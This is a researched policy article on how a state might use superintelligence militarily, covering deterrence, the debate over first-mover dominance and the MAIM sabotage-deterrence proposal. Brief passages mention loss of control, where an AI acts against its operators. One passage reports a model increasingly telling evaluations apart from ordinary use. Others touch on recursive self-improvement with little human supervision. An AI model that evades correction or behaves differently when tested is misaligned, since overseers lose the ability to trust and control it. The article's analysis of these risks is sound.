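# Superintelligence as a military weapon: weapons design, strategy, lethal drones and economic sabotage

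## What superintelligence is and how a government could use it as a weapon

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how states should handle the technology, defines superintelligence as artificial intelligence (AI) vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No government or company has shown that it has such a system. Strategists discuss it because a state that could run as many copies as its computer chips allow, all capable of expert-level research, planning and hacking, might gain a large advantage over every other state. It could use the system against rivals by designing new weapons, planning military strategy, controlling lethal drones and damaging their economies. Whether any of this would overturn the balance of power is in dispute.

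Because the definition includes the words "nearly all", it excludes a program that beats every human only at chess. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Today's do not qualify either, because they do some work better than experts and other work badly. Narrow military AI, which is software built for one job such as picking out vehicles in images, is even further from the definition. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, excludes image recognition and the last phase of targeting and studies general systems that "plan, reason, and coordinate". The paper notes that the boundary between narrow and general systems is blurring as general models take over specialised jobs.

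The US government now uses almost the same word much more loosely. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The text of the order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, although the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era. That law, as reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, which would include a program that recommends films.

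The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute, though it gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition. The Straits Times reports in *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) that Trump has since announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes him telling guests at the White House that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", but he was talking about an industry that already exists. The remark is evidence of how an American president sees the competition with China, but not that anyone has built, or is about to build, superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

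### A weapon and a maker of weapons

A superintelligence would produce designs, plans, software and commands, and the harm would depend on what people and machines did with them. A rival who knows a missile's range, accuracy and warhead can dig shelters, build interceptors or buy missiles of its own, but a superintelligence would have none of these properties. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore describe it as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation" rather than just one new weapon.

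That makes the threat broader, because the rival cannot know which weapon to prepare for. It also makes the threat less direct, because a design can't be used until somebody has found the materials, run the tests, built the factory and trained the crews. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it, and compared an unprepared force to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Cyberattack is the closest to an exception, because the software is itself the weapon.

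General-purpose tools have upset the balance of power before. Pruet and colleagues give the example of the marine chronometer, a clock for finding longitude at sea. Its makers meant it for commercial navigation, but it also let European navies reach countries that distance had protected.

### The four uses

Weapons design is the most far-reaching use. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. That would bring a century of ordinary progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. The navy would then be deploying a submarine built to be undetectable for decades against sensors generations more advanced than those it was designed to evade. A sensor network that could find such submarines would be a superweapon, meaning a new weapon or defence that would overturn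 the military balance. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured a speed-up of that kind.

In strategy, a superintelligence's advantage would come from seeing further ahead. Suppose a general is offered a chance to move his supply depots closer to the front. The move looks good for the next three decisions but proves ruinous at the sixth, when the enemy cuts the only road. Pruet and colleagues call this a trap and argue that a side that plans far enough ahead to see it can set it for an opponent who has no way of noticing. Militaries would probably first encounter this capability in a decision-support system, which is software that proposes targets, plans or assessments that a human is supposed to approve.

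Of the military uses of superintelligence, drone warfare is the closest to what existing hardware can do. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A superintelligence could coordinate thousands of these weapons at once. If ordered to stop an armoured column, it could divide the vehicles among its drones and reassign targets as drones were shot down, faster than human officers could follow. This would make it harder to meet the standard that diplomats call meaningful human control, under which a person must understand each use of force and be able to decide on it or stop it. States disagree about what the standard requires.

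Economic sabotage is deliberate covert or deniable damage to another state's industry, finance, infrastructure or research. For example, a state could cause a series of power failures in a rival's industrial region that each look like an ordinary fault, while factories lose months of output. Hendrycks and colleagues also imagine an extreme version, a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Outproducing a rival differs from sabotage because it would ruin competitors without an attack. Pat Fitch, a deputy director of the Los Alamos laboratory, described to Pruet and colleagues a developer that goes quiet, puts fusion power on the grid or sells an electric car for $500, and so comes to own the world economy.

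### Nuclear deterrence and decisive strategic advantage

A state trying to dominate the world with these tools would have to contend with its rivals' nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence prevents an attack by making its consequences unbearable for the attacker. It depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack of its own. If both sides have this capability, neither can gain by striking first, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. A disarming first strike would remove a rival's second-strike capability by destroying or blocking so much of its nuclear force that it could not retaliate effectively. Submarines are especially important to deterrence because they are the hardest part of that force to find.

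The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, lists the conditions for nuclear deterrence that an attacker could try to undo. Leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, which they cannot do if the attack kills them first. Enough weapons must survive to be launched. The retaliation must also hurt the attacker in a way it cares about, which missile defences or a very good system of shelters might prevent. If an attacker's technology leaves all of these conditions in place, it still has to fear nuclear retaliation, however large its advantage in conventional war.

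Hendrycks and colleagues similarly distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue adversaries in many conflicts while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact, and one with a "strategic monopoly" could disregard those deterrents too. Destroying a rival's power grid by cyberattack is an example of subnuclear dominance, while finding all its submarines and mobile missile launchers could lead to a strategic monopoly. Examples of subnuclear dominance are not enough to support claims about AI and world domination, which would require a strategic monopoly.

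The higher level is usually called decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. pimpale traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had already written in 2005 about a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and in the book a decisive strategic advantage is the ability to create one. Bostrom distinguished that ability from the willingness to use it, but pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its owner could, and plausibly would, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. By this definition, the same weapon may be decisive for one owner and useless to another. For example, a disease that killed nearly everyone might be useful to a terrorist group, but no democracy would release it.

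pimpale also asks of each route how long its owner would need to control the AI before the advantage was real. This is one form of breakout time, the time a state needs, after it starts breaking a limit or using its lead, to gain a military advantage. If breakout took years, rivals could respond; if it took days, they might learn of it only afterwards.

### How near AI stands in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. Its newest results are from November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on press reports of the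 update, says the best models now finish tasks of about one working week and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. No model met the standard on work that calls for judgment and has no checkable answer.

OpenAI's records show its AI agents doing less well on work from its own research staff. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the agents complete 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring model training to 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Staff said that people still came up with most of the main ideas behind the newest models. The agents therefore succeed about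 half the time on office tasks that take a person a few hours, compared with about a week for METR's tasks. Part of the gap may reflect which tasks staff choose to delegate, since OpenAI cautions that employees may have changed the mix as the models improved.

Naam treats the gap as the main finding in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that can be scored automatically, that records from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons, and that the distance between forecasts and real work is growing. Fithian (2026) raises a statistical objection in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking humans thirty minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks taking two, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to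 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Equal multiples on the chart therefore need not be equal steps in ability. Outside that range, he found the relation between human time and difficulty close to a straight line, so his correction affects the early part of the trend more than the recent part.

Other observers think the pace is increasing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a METR investigation of the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to AI research probably accounts for most of the difference. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. The published version omits the analysis of bottlenecks,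 which an outsider would need to judge that extrapolation. OpenAI rates its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its own scale, and "High" for AI self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The forecasts are correspondingly far apart. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, found believers in AI dominance naming dates for superintelligence as early as 2026 to 2029, while Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had given a range of 5 to 20 years. The measurements of late 2026 do not show superintelligence. They cover software and AI research, where data is plentiful and feedback is quick, so they are a poor guide to how well a model would run a military campaign or develop a sensor that has to work in salt water. But they do make it hard to dismiss superintelligence as a remote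 possibility, especially in cyberattack.

### Evidence about a system that does not exist

Nobody can test a superintelligence, so every claim about its military value rests on indirect evidence, much of it argument from premises. Amadori and colleagues reconstruct the case for dominance in three steps: automated research gives one state a growing lead in AI, the lead yields new weapons, and the weapons neutralise all rivals. The three steps together may be unlikely even if each one sounds likely. Hypothetically, if each step had a 70 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all three holding would be only about one in three.

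War games put people, or present-day AI models, into an imagined crisis and record what they do. These games can uncover fears and misreadings that no theorist had thought of. But the organisers have to decide beforehand what the AI in the game can do. If they let it find every submarine, the game may teach something about how frightened leaders behave, but it can't show whether a real AI could find the submarines.

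Existing military AI and laboratory tests provide real evidence, but today's systems are a long way from superintelligence. The tests are also becoming less reliable. OpenAI reported more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra distinguishes an evaluation from ordinary use than it had seen in the previous model. Scientific research is the ability that matters most for weapons design, but Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of AI's effect on it and no sound way to project that effect forward.

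There are few historical cases with known outcomes, and people read them in opposite ways. For some years early in the Cold War, the United States was the only country with practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. As pimpale recounts, senior officers urged a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but the idea never went further than a strategy exercise. A sceptic can conclude that even a nuclear monopoly did not bring world domination, though a believer can answer that the United States chose not to try. Predictions of new weapons also have a mixed record. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, while the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, one day before Leo Szilard sketched the chain reaction.

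Expert opinion fills some of the gaps, but it calls for caution. None of the national security leaders whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed claimed they could predict this future. Many of the best-informed people also have a stake in the answer. OpenAI sells the systems its researchers write about, and Hendrycks and colleagues are arguing for a policy.

### Four positions

On this evidence people have arrived at four views of what a government should do.

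- Advocates of dominance want their own state or alliance to reach superintelligence first, because they expect the first owner to be able to overpower everyone else.
- Sceptics doubt that dominance is possible and expect AI to change economies and armies without letting one state prevail over all the others.
- Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the form of deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, want states to threaten sabotage against any rival's bid for AI dominance.
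- Advocates of restraint want states to hold back, under agreements with verification (the means by which one party checks that another is keeping its word), because they fear accidental war and loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct it.

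## Would the first state to have it dominate the others?

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that states with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. He says a country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it with other strengths, but superintelligence would speed up every military technology at once.

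Aschenbrenner's argument starts with a state that runs billions of artificial scientists, engineers and technicians, each smarter than the best human, and sets them to work on weapons. In his scenario, they make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, he writes, a twentieth-century army would have gone from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, to nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision strikes a couple of years after that.

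A state must also manufacture the weapons, so he next considers robot production. In his account, once AI has solved robotics, machines take over physical labour and robot factories multiply. He thinks economic growth could then reach tens of per cent a year. An economy growing by 30 per cent a year would be almost fourteen times larger after ten years, compared with about a third larger at 3 per cent. The leading state could build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, giving it more weapons than its rivals as well as better ones.

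Aschenbrenner expects the leader to eventually gain complete superiority, so that it could destroy even a rival's nuclear forces before they were used, without significant casualties of its own. He thinks a lead of one to three years would be enough, and a few months might be if AI improved itself very fast. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow the process, but argues that the leader would only need weapons a few decades ahead of everyone else's.

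Aschenbrenner doesn't assume that the United States will win. China can make adequate AI chips, builds power stations much faster than the United States and, in his view, could easily steal the key research from American companies. He wants a lead of about two years, partly so that the United States could delay for six months and still be ahead if its systems became hard to control. He proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. He considers a treaty before that point fanciful, because a state that broke it could gain a decisive lead within months.

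### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, yet the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. He credits guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights, and puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence made research ten times faster, a lead of two or three years in AI would produce a gap of the same size.

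The casualty figures, if anything, understate the mismatch, since about half of the 292 died from causes other than enemy action. Why the coalition lost so few is less certain. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) tries to explain its loss rate, which was under one soldier in 3,000 and less than a tenth of Israel's in its lopsided victory of 1967. Better equipment does not seem to be the whole answer, because two divisions of US Marines fought mainly in tanks from the 1960s, without the thermal sights and modern armour of the army's M1A1, and lost fewer tanks than the army did.

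Bombing had not removed the opposition either. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign, and Biddle estimates that at least 600 belonged to units that fought back, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. He concludes that the coalition's technology and its greater skill each made the other more effective. Iraqi crews shot badly, prepared their positions poorly and failed to warn one another of attacks, and the new weapons made these mistakes fatal. In the battle of 73 Easting, an American unit with 9 tanks and 12 other armoured vehicles hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other vehicles in about 40 minutes.

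In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) recounts how he reran that battle under different conditions, using a minute-by-minute computer reconstruction that researchers had built. When he gave the Americans less advanced technology and left the Iraqi mistakes in place, American losses rose about tenfold. When he removed the mistakes, the technology no longer produced its astonishing results. He thinks that against a defender without those faults, coalition casualties would probably have matched or exceeded the much higher numbers that planners had feared. A simulation can't prove this, but the Marines' record supports it too.

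The political scientist Daryl Press disagrees, arguing that either technology or skill alone was enough for a rout. He cites a battle in which skilled but poorly equipped Marines repelled an Iraqi attack without losses. Biddle replies that defending is easier than attacking, and that Press explains why the coalition won easily but not why it lost almost nobody, which is the puzzle. The distinction matters for Aschenbrenner's argument because low losses are harder to achieve than an easy win, and he claims that a superintelligent state could obliterate a rival's forces with almost no losses of its own.

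The Gulf War therefore shows only that a technological lead of a few decades can bring a nearly bloodless victory when skilled troops have already trained with the new weapons and the enemy makes many mistakes. Aschenbrenner could answer that a superintelligence would supply the skill too, by flying the drones and planning the attacks itself. That is possible, but the Gulf War isn't evidence for it.

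The coalition's success in the Gulf War also gave its future rivals a reason to catch up. An essay from NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, describes how Russia and China took the war as proof that technology was now decisive and gradually began adapting their forces. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) adds that Chinese military documents drew lessons mostly about joint operations and new technology, and gave too little weight to training.

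### Two tiers of superweapon

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so its defeat doesn't show what would happen to a state that did. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two tiers of advantage, and the war is evidence only about the lower one, "subnuclear dominance". Their examples of weapons for that tier include next-generation drones and electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics. A state with such weapons might defeat China in a war over Taiwan, but it could not march on Beijing without risking a nuclear attack on its own cities.

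Their examples for the upper tier, a "strategic monopoly", include a missile defence that stops any counterattack and a "fog of war machine", whose deceptions would be so elaborate that the rival's leaders could not tell what was happening. They add that there may be superweapons no one can yet foresee. Aschenbrenner's automated scientists and robot factories could bring a state to the lower tier, but it would reach the upper tier only with his final step, removing the rival's nuclear forces.

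Hendrycks and colleagues write that a sole owner of superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Like the Gulf War comparison, this one is weakened by the fact that weapons were only part of the cause. Smallpox and tens of thousands of indigenous allies also did much to bring down the Aztec empire. Unlike Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and colleagues don't recommend trying to gain such an advantage, and they expect rivals to sabotage any attempt.

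### Amodei's lead for democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that a group of democracies should hold the lead. Amadori and colleagues quote his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he hopes democracies can become strong enough economically and militarily to prevent autocracies from undermining, conquering or sabotaging them. Superior AI might then give them a "durable advantage" and bring about an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. In a later essay on export controls, he wrote that companies in democracies must have better models than China's if they want to prevail.

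His version puts more weight on protection than Aschenbrenner's, but it also needs a lasting lead. Amadori and colleagues note that people who hold such views present the race as one democracies have to attempt, and generally don't predict with confidence that democracies will win it. Amodei also wants limits on how a democracy uses the technology. According to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which relays New York Times reporting, he told the Pentagon that Anthropic would supply the military only if it received assurances against domestic surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons.

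On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay saying that developers must improve AI more slowly. The news agency ANI (September 2026) summarised his plan as outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and, finally, cooperation between countries. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the heads of xAI and OpenAI, backed calls to slow down.

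The two positions are compatible if the lead is long or if China slows down as well. A country two years ahead can spend six months on safety and still be eighteen months ahead, which is how Aschenbrenner would use a lead, but a country only six months ahead would lose its whole lead. The shorter the American lead is, the more democracies would need China's cooperation to slow down, as Amodei urges, and still stay ahead.

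### Washington and Beijing

The US government rejects a slowdown. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI official, said on 23 September, hours before Xi Jinping arrived in the United States, that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". He wants to keep American dominance in AI and turn the commercial lead of American companies to military use, MeriTalk reports. He said up to two million people a week now use the department's AI platform, compared with about 80,000 who had used AI there before. Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, called AI a race the country cannot lose, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, which cites Politico. President Trump agrees with them and considers fears about AI unfounded.

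Pentagon directives also use the language of a race. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) quotes a memorandum that the defence secretary signed on 9 January. In it, he told the armed forces to design systems with parts they can replace at commercial speed, to keep "overmatch" in "the AI arms race". Singh objects that the memorandum takes the race for granted. Some members of Congress also object. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to pause advanced AI until safeguards exist, and wants Trump and Xi to agree to ban superintelligence.

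In these official statements, "dominance" means having the best AI industry and the armed forces that use AI best. A government could want both while believing that no lead in AI would ever neutralize China's nuclear deterrent. None of the statements claims that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Outsiders know less about Beijing's thinking. In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. US intelligence agencies likewise say in their March 2026 threat assessment that China aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. That article describes a national effort that draws civilian AI companies into military modernisation. An opinion article in the same publication, *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the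 Last War*, instead describes fiercely competitive companies that care more about price and wide use than about having the best model.

Both descriptions could be accurate, since a state can direct some companies while most compete for customers. Neither shows that China's leaders aim to reach superintelligence first and use it to subdue everyone else, which is a different goal from leading the world in AI by 2030. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that he did not know their intentions.

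### Why sceptics expect no lasting dominance

Estimates put the American lead over China at less than a year. The Cipher Brief's article on the fastest military puts the best open Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones, and cites an estimate of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI. The Cipher Brief's opinion article puts the lead at two to three months, down from more than a year. These comparisons cover models that outsiders can test. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, points out that China also operates non-public models, so the real gap may be larger or smaller.

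Imitation keeps the gap between the leader and its rivals short, and much of it requires no break-in. In distillation, a developer sends a rival's public model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) warns that adversaries can use this method to copy the logic of the commercial models on which the American military relies. A government could block distillation by keeping its best system secret, and rivals would then have to steal the model or the methods behind it. Aschenbrenner fears such theft, and thinks someone could pass on the essential methods in a one-hour call. He agrees with the sceptics that a leader's advances reach its rivals, but he believes strict security could prevent this.

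Those who expect the first state to dominate reply that automated research would widen the gap in capability. This is the first step of their argument as Amadori and colleagues reconstruct it. Suppose two countries are on the same path, six months apart, and the capability of their systems doubles every year. The leader's systems are then about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable. Nobody knows what such a ratio would mean in a war, but the example shows why a short lead could matter much more in future than it does now. The follower would still reach the same level six months later, unless the leader used that time to stop it.

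Sceptics doubt that armed forces could exploit a short lead in AI. Militaries take years to turn new AI into a battlefield advantage, The Cipher Brief notes, so a lead of a few months may be gone before it has any effect. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the outlet that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to the side that deploys them faster and connects them better to its command systems. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates the obstacles. In July the Air Force ordered contractors to remove the company's products from weapons software by 1 September, but about a month later it told them they didn't have to do so immediately. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency kept testing Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber operations, according to Hindustan Times.

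The political scientist James Fearon makes a related argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people. A military idea has to go through engineering, production and training before it can be used, so the greatest gain may go to the state that makes its arms industry radically more efficient. Fearon thinks that depends more on politics and organisation than on AI. His one exception is a case where only one side has AI that can secure its own networks and disable the other side's communications and sensors. That side's conventional forces might then gain a great deal, at least for a while.

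Fearon argues that even a huge conventional advantage would give a state little leverage over a nuclear power. If the American arms industry were many times more productive than it is today, the United States still could not safely force North Korea to surrender. This argument doesn't apply to rivals that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector, and they might have good reason to fear the first state with superintelligence.

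The sceptical case is strongest against the claim that one state could rule all the others, because that would require a lead that is long, secret and usable against nuclear powers. It is weaker against the claim that one state could dominate below the nuclear threshold. The gap is now short and adoption is slow, but advocates of dominance expect superintelligence to change both. They have not yet shown that AI would speed up procurement, construction and training as much as it speeds up research.

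### When a false belief is enough

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, argues in the same collection that the dispute could lead to war even if the sceptics are right, because leaders act on what they believe about AGI. Suppose no AI could ever neutralise China's nuclear forces, but China's leaders become convinced that an American system will do so next year. They might attack American AI projects while they still can. The United States might make the opposite mistake, and a state that already had AGI might strike to keep others from getting it.

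In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr notes that great powers afraid of being subjugated have sometimes resorted to preventive war. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. But Hendrycks and colleagues mention two proposals that were never carried out, Bertrand Russell's for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. Fear of a rival's future weapon makes leaders consider an attack, but they often decide against it.

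*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants had to recommend how the US government should respond to a newly developed AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave its first owner an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants didn't have to face the consequences of their recommendations, so this is weak evidence of what a president would do, but it does show that the belief shaped their advice.

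Mueller himself doesn't think war is likely, because leaders tend to avoid risks they can see. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, he suggests that China might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. China would then have reason to spy on American laboratories rather than destroy them. He advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do in war, but admits that governments have little control over this because AI companies have strong reasons to promise their investors a revolution.

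His argument also points to a problem with Aschenbrenner's plan. To get a deal, the United States would have to convince China that it had lost the race, which is the belief most likely to provoke an attack. China would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a state that no longer had reason to fear it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare for any outcome of the race by making its AI industry harder to disable and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons.

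### The factual questions that divide the two sides

Much of the disagreement is about quantities, such as how far AI can speed up AI research before the research runs short of chips, electricity or experimental results. If the speedup is small, a six-month lead will matter as little in war as it does today. People also disagree about how long a government could keep its best models and methods from spies while using them on a large scale.

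The two sides also disagree about how long it would take to turn a design into a working force. If AI cut ten years of weapons research to one but construction and training still took five, a rival a few months behind would have plenty of time to respond. Robot factories might shorten those five years, and a cyberattack might avoid that delay entirely. Biddle's findings leave it uncertain whether superior machines would repeat the results of the 1991 Gulf War against a skilled opponent that expected them and had AI of its own.

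The last question is whether any of these weapons could disable a nuclear arsenal, and whether a leader could be sure enough of that to order the attack. Even if the answer is no, the first state to have superintelligence might still dominate the others in a war fought without nuclear weapons.

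## The proposal to deter rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects

A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to overpower it could attack the project before the system is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues think powerful states will want to do this whether or not anyone recommends it, and they propose using the threat of such attacks as a deterrent. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), no state would try to reach superintelligence alone, because it would expect others to sabotage the attempt. They predict that states will make these threats and advise how to make them clear and predictable.

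### Why states would threaten sabotage

A rival's project could threaten a state in two ways. If it succeeds, the rival may gain weapons that the state cannot resist. If the rival loses control of its system, the system may harm every country. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, argue that promises would not remove the fear of such weapons, since Russia would be unlikely to trust an assurance that the United States would use superintelligence peacefully. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says foreign governments may fear "trampling", in which the United States would use a decisive advantage against their country's survival. The risk of the United States losing control of its system would give even its allies a reason to object.

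Hendrycks and Khoja use the term "intelligence recursion" for fully automated recursive self-improvement. Both dangers would grow during a recursion, because the leader could pull further ahead while people supervised very little of the work. This is why they most want states to deter recursion.

Without threats of sabotage, fear of a shared disaster may not stop a race. Tan (2025) explains why with a mathematical model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Suppose that winning is worth 50 to a state and losing is worth nothing, and that either way there is a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that does 1,000 worth of harm to everyone. The expected harm is 100 whether the state wins or loses, so winning is still better by 50. Making the disaster a thousand times worse would not change that difference. Sabotage could, because it would mainly harm the state that raced. Tan's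 result depends on assuming that the loser gets nothing and that one state's caution does not make the disaster less likely. He notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that states could cooperate stably if they chose before the race began and feared disaster more than they valued winning.

### The ladder and the rules around it

The threatened actions escalate. A state would begin with espionage to learn what its rival was building. It could then secretly sabotage a training run, the long computation that produces a model. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on data centres, and it would bomb them only as a last resort. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds killing leading researchers and, at the extreme, nuclear attacks on AI infrastructure. Delaney thinks the most severe actions are much less likely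 than the mildest.

Several measures are meant to keep this from turning into open war. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to say in advance how they would respond to particular activities, and to keep discussing where the limits lie. States would let rivals check on their projects and would avoid fortifying data centres in ways that looked like preparing for a bid for dominance. Delaney adds that anyone who favours MAIM should want companies to build data centres far from important civilian and military sites, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja see the arrangement as a way to gain some years until states can move to a system that relies more on verification.

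### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction but works differently. A state with second-strike capability can wait, but under MAIM a state must act before its rival has the capability it fears. If it waits too long, it may no longer be able to act. Mazarr says this reverses the logic that kept the peace in the Cold War.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say sabotage works even if the victim never learns who did it, because the aim is to disrupt a project, not to punish an attack. Anonymous sabotage can do that damage, but it is a problem for the escalation ladder, because they also want early sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. Engineers who blame a failed training run on a software fault will not receive the warning.

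Countries have made preventive attacks on rivals' nuclear programmes several times. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China had a small arsenal, but did not attack. Even a successful raid may not end a programme. Iraq continued its work in secret after 1981, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 war.

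An attack on American or Chinese AI would be an attack on a nuclear power. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless activity. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis and might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over air strikes and settled the crisis with a bargain, so the case also suggests that leaders look for milder steps first.

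### When sabotage would pay

An invented example shows what a leader would have to weigh. Sabotage pays when:

(chance it works) × (chance the rival would dominate) × (loss if it does) > (chance of war) × (cost of war)

Suppose that an attack on a rival's data centres has a 60 per cent chance of working. Without it, the rival has a 30 per cent chance of gaining dominance, which would be a loss of 100 on some scale. The attack then prevents an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.3 × 100 = 18. If it brings a 10 per cent chance of a war with a loss of 150, the expected loss from war is 15 and sabotage is worthwhile. If the chance of war is 15 per cent, the expected loss is 22.5 and sabotage is not worthwhile. The threshold is 12 per cent, and no intelligence service could reliably tell a president whether the true risk was above or below it.

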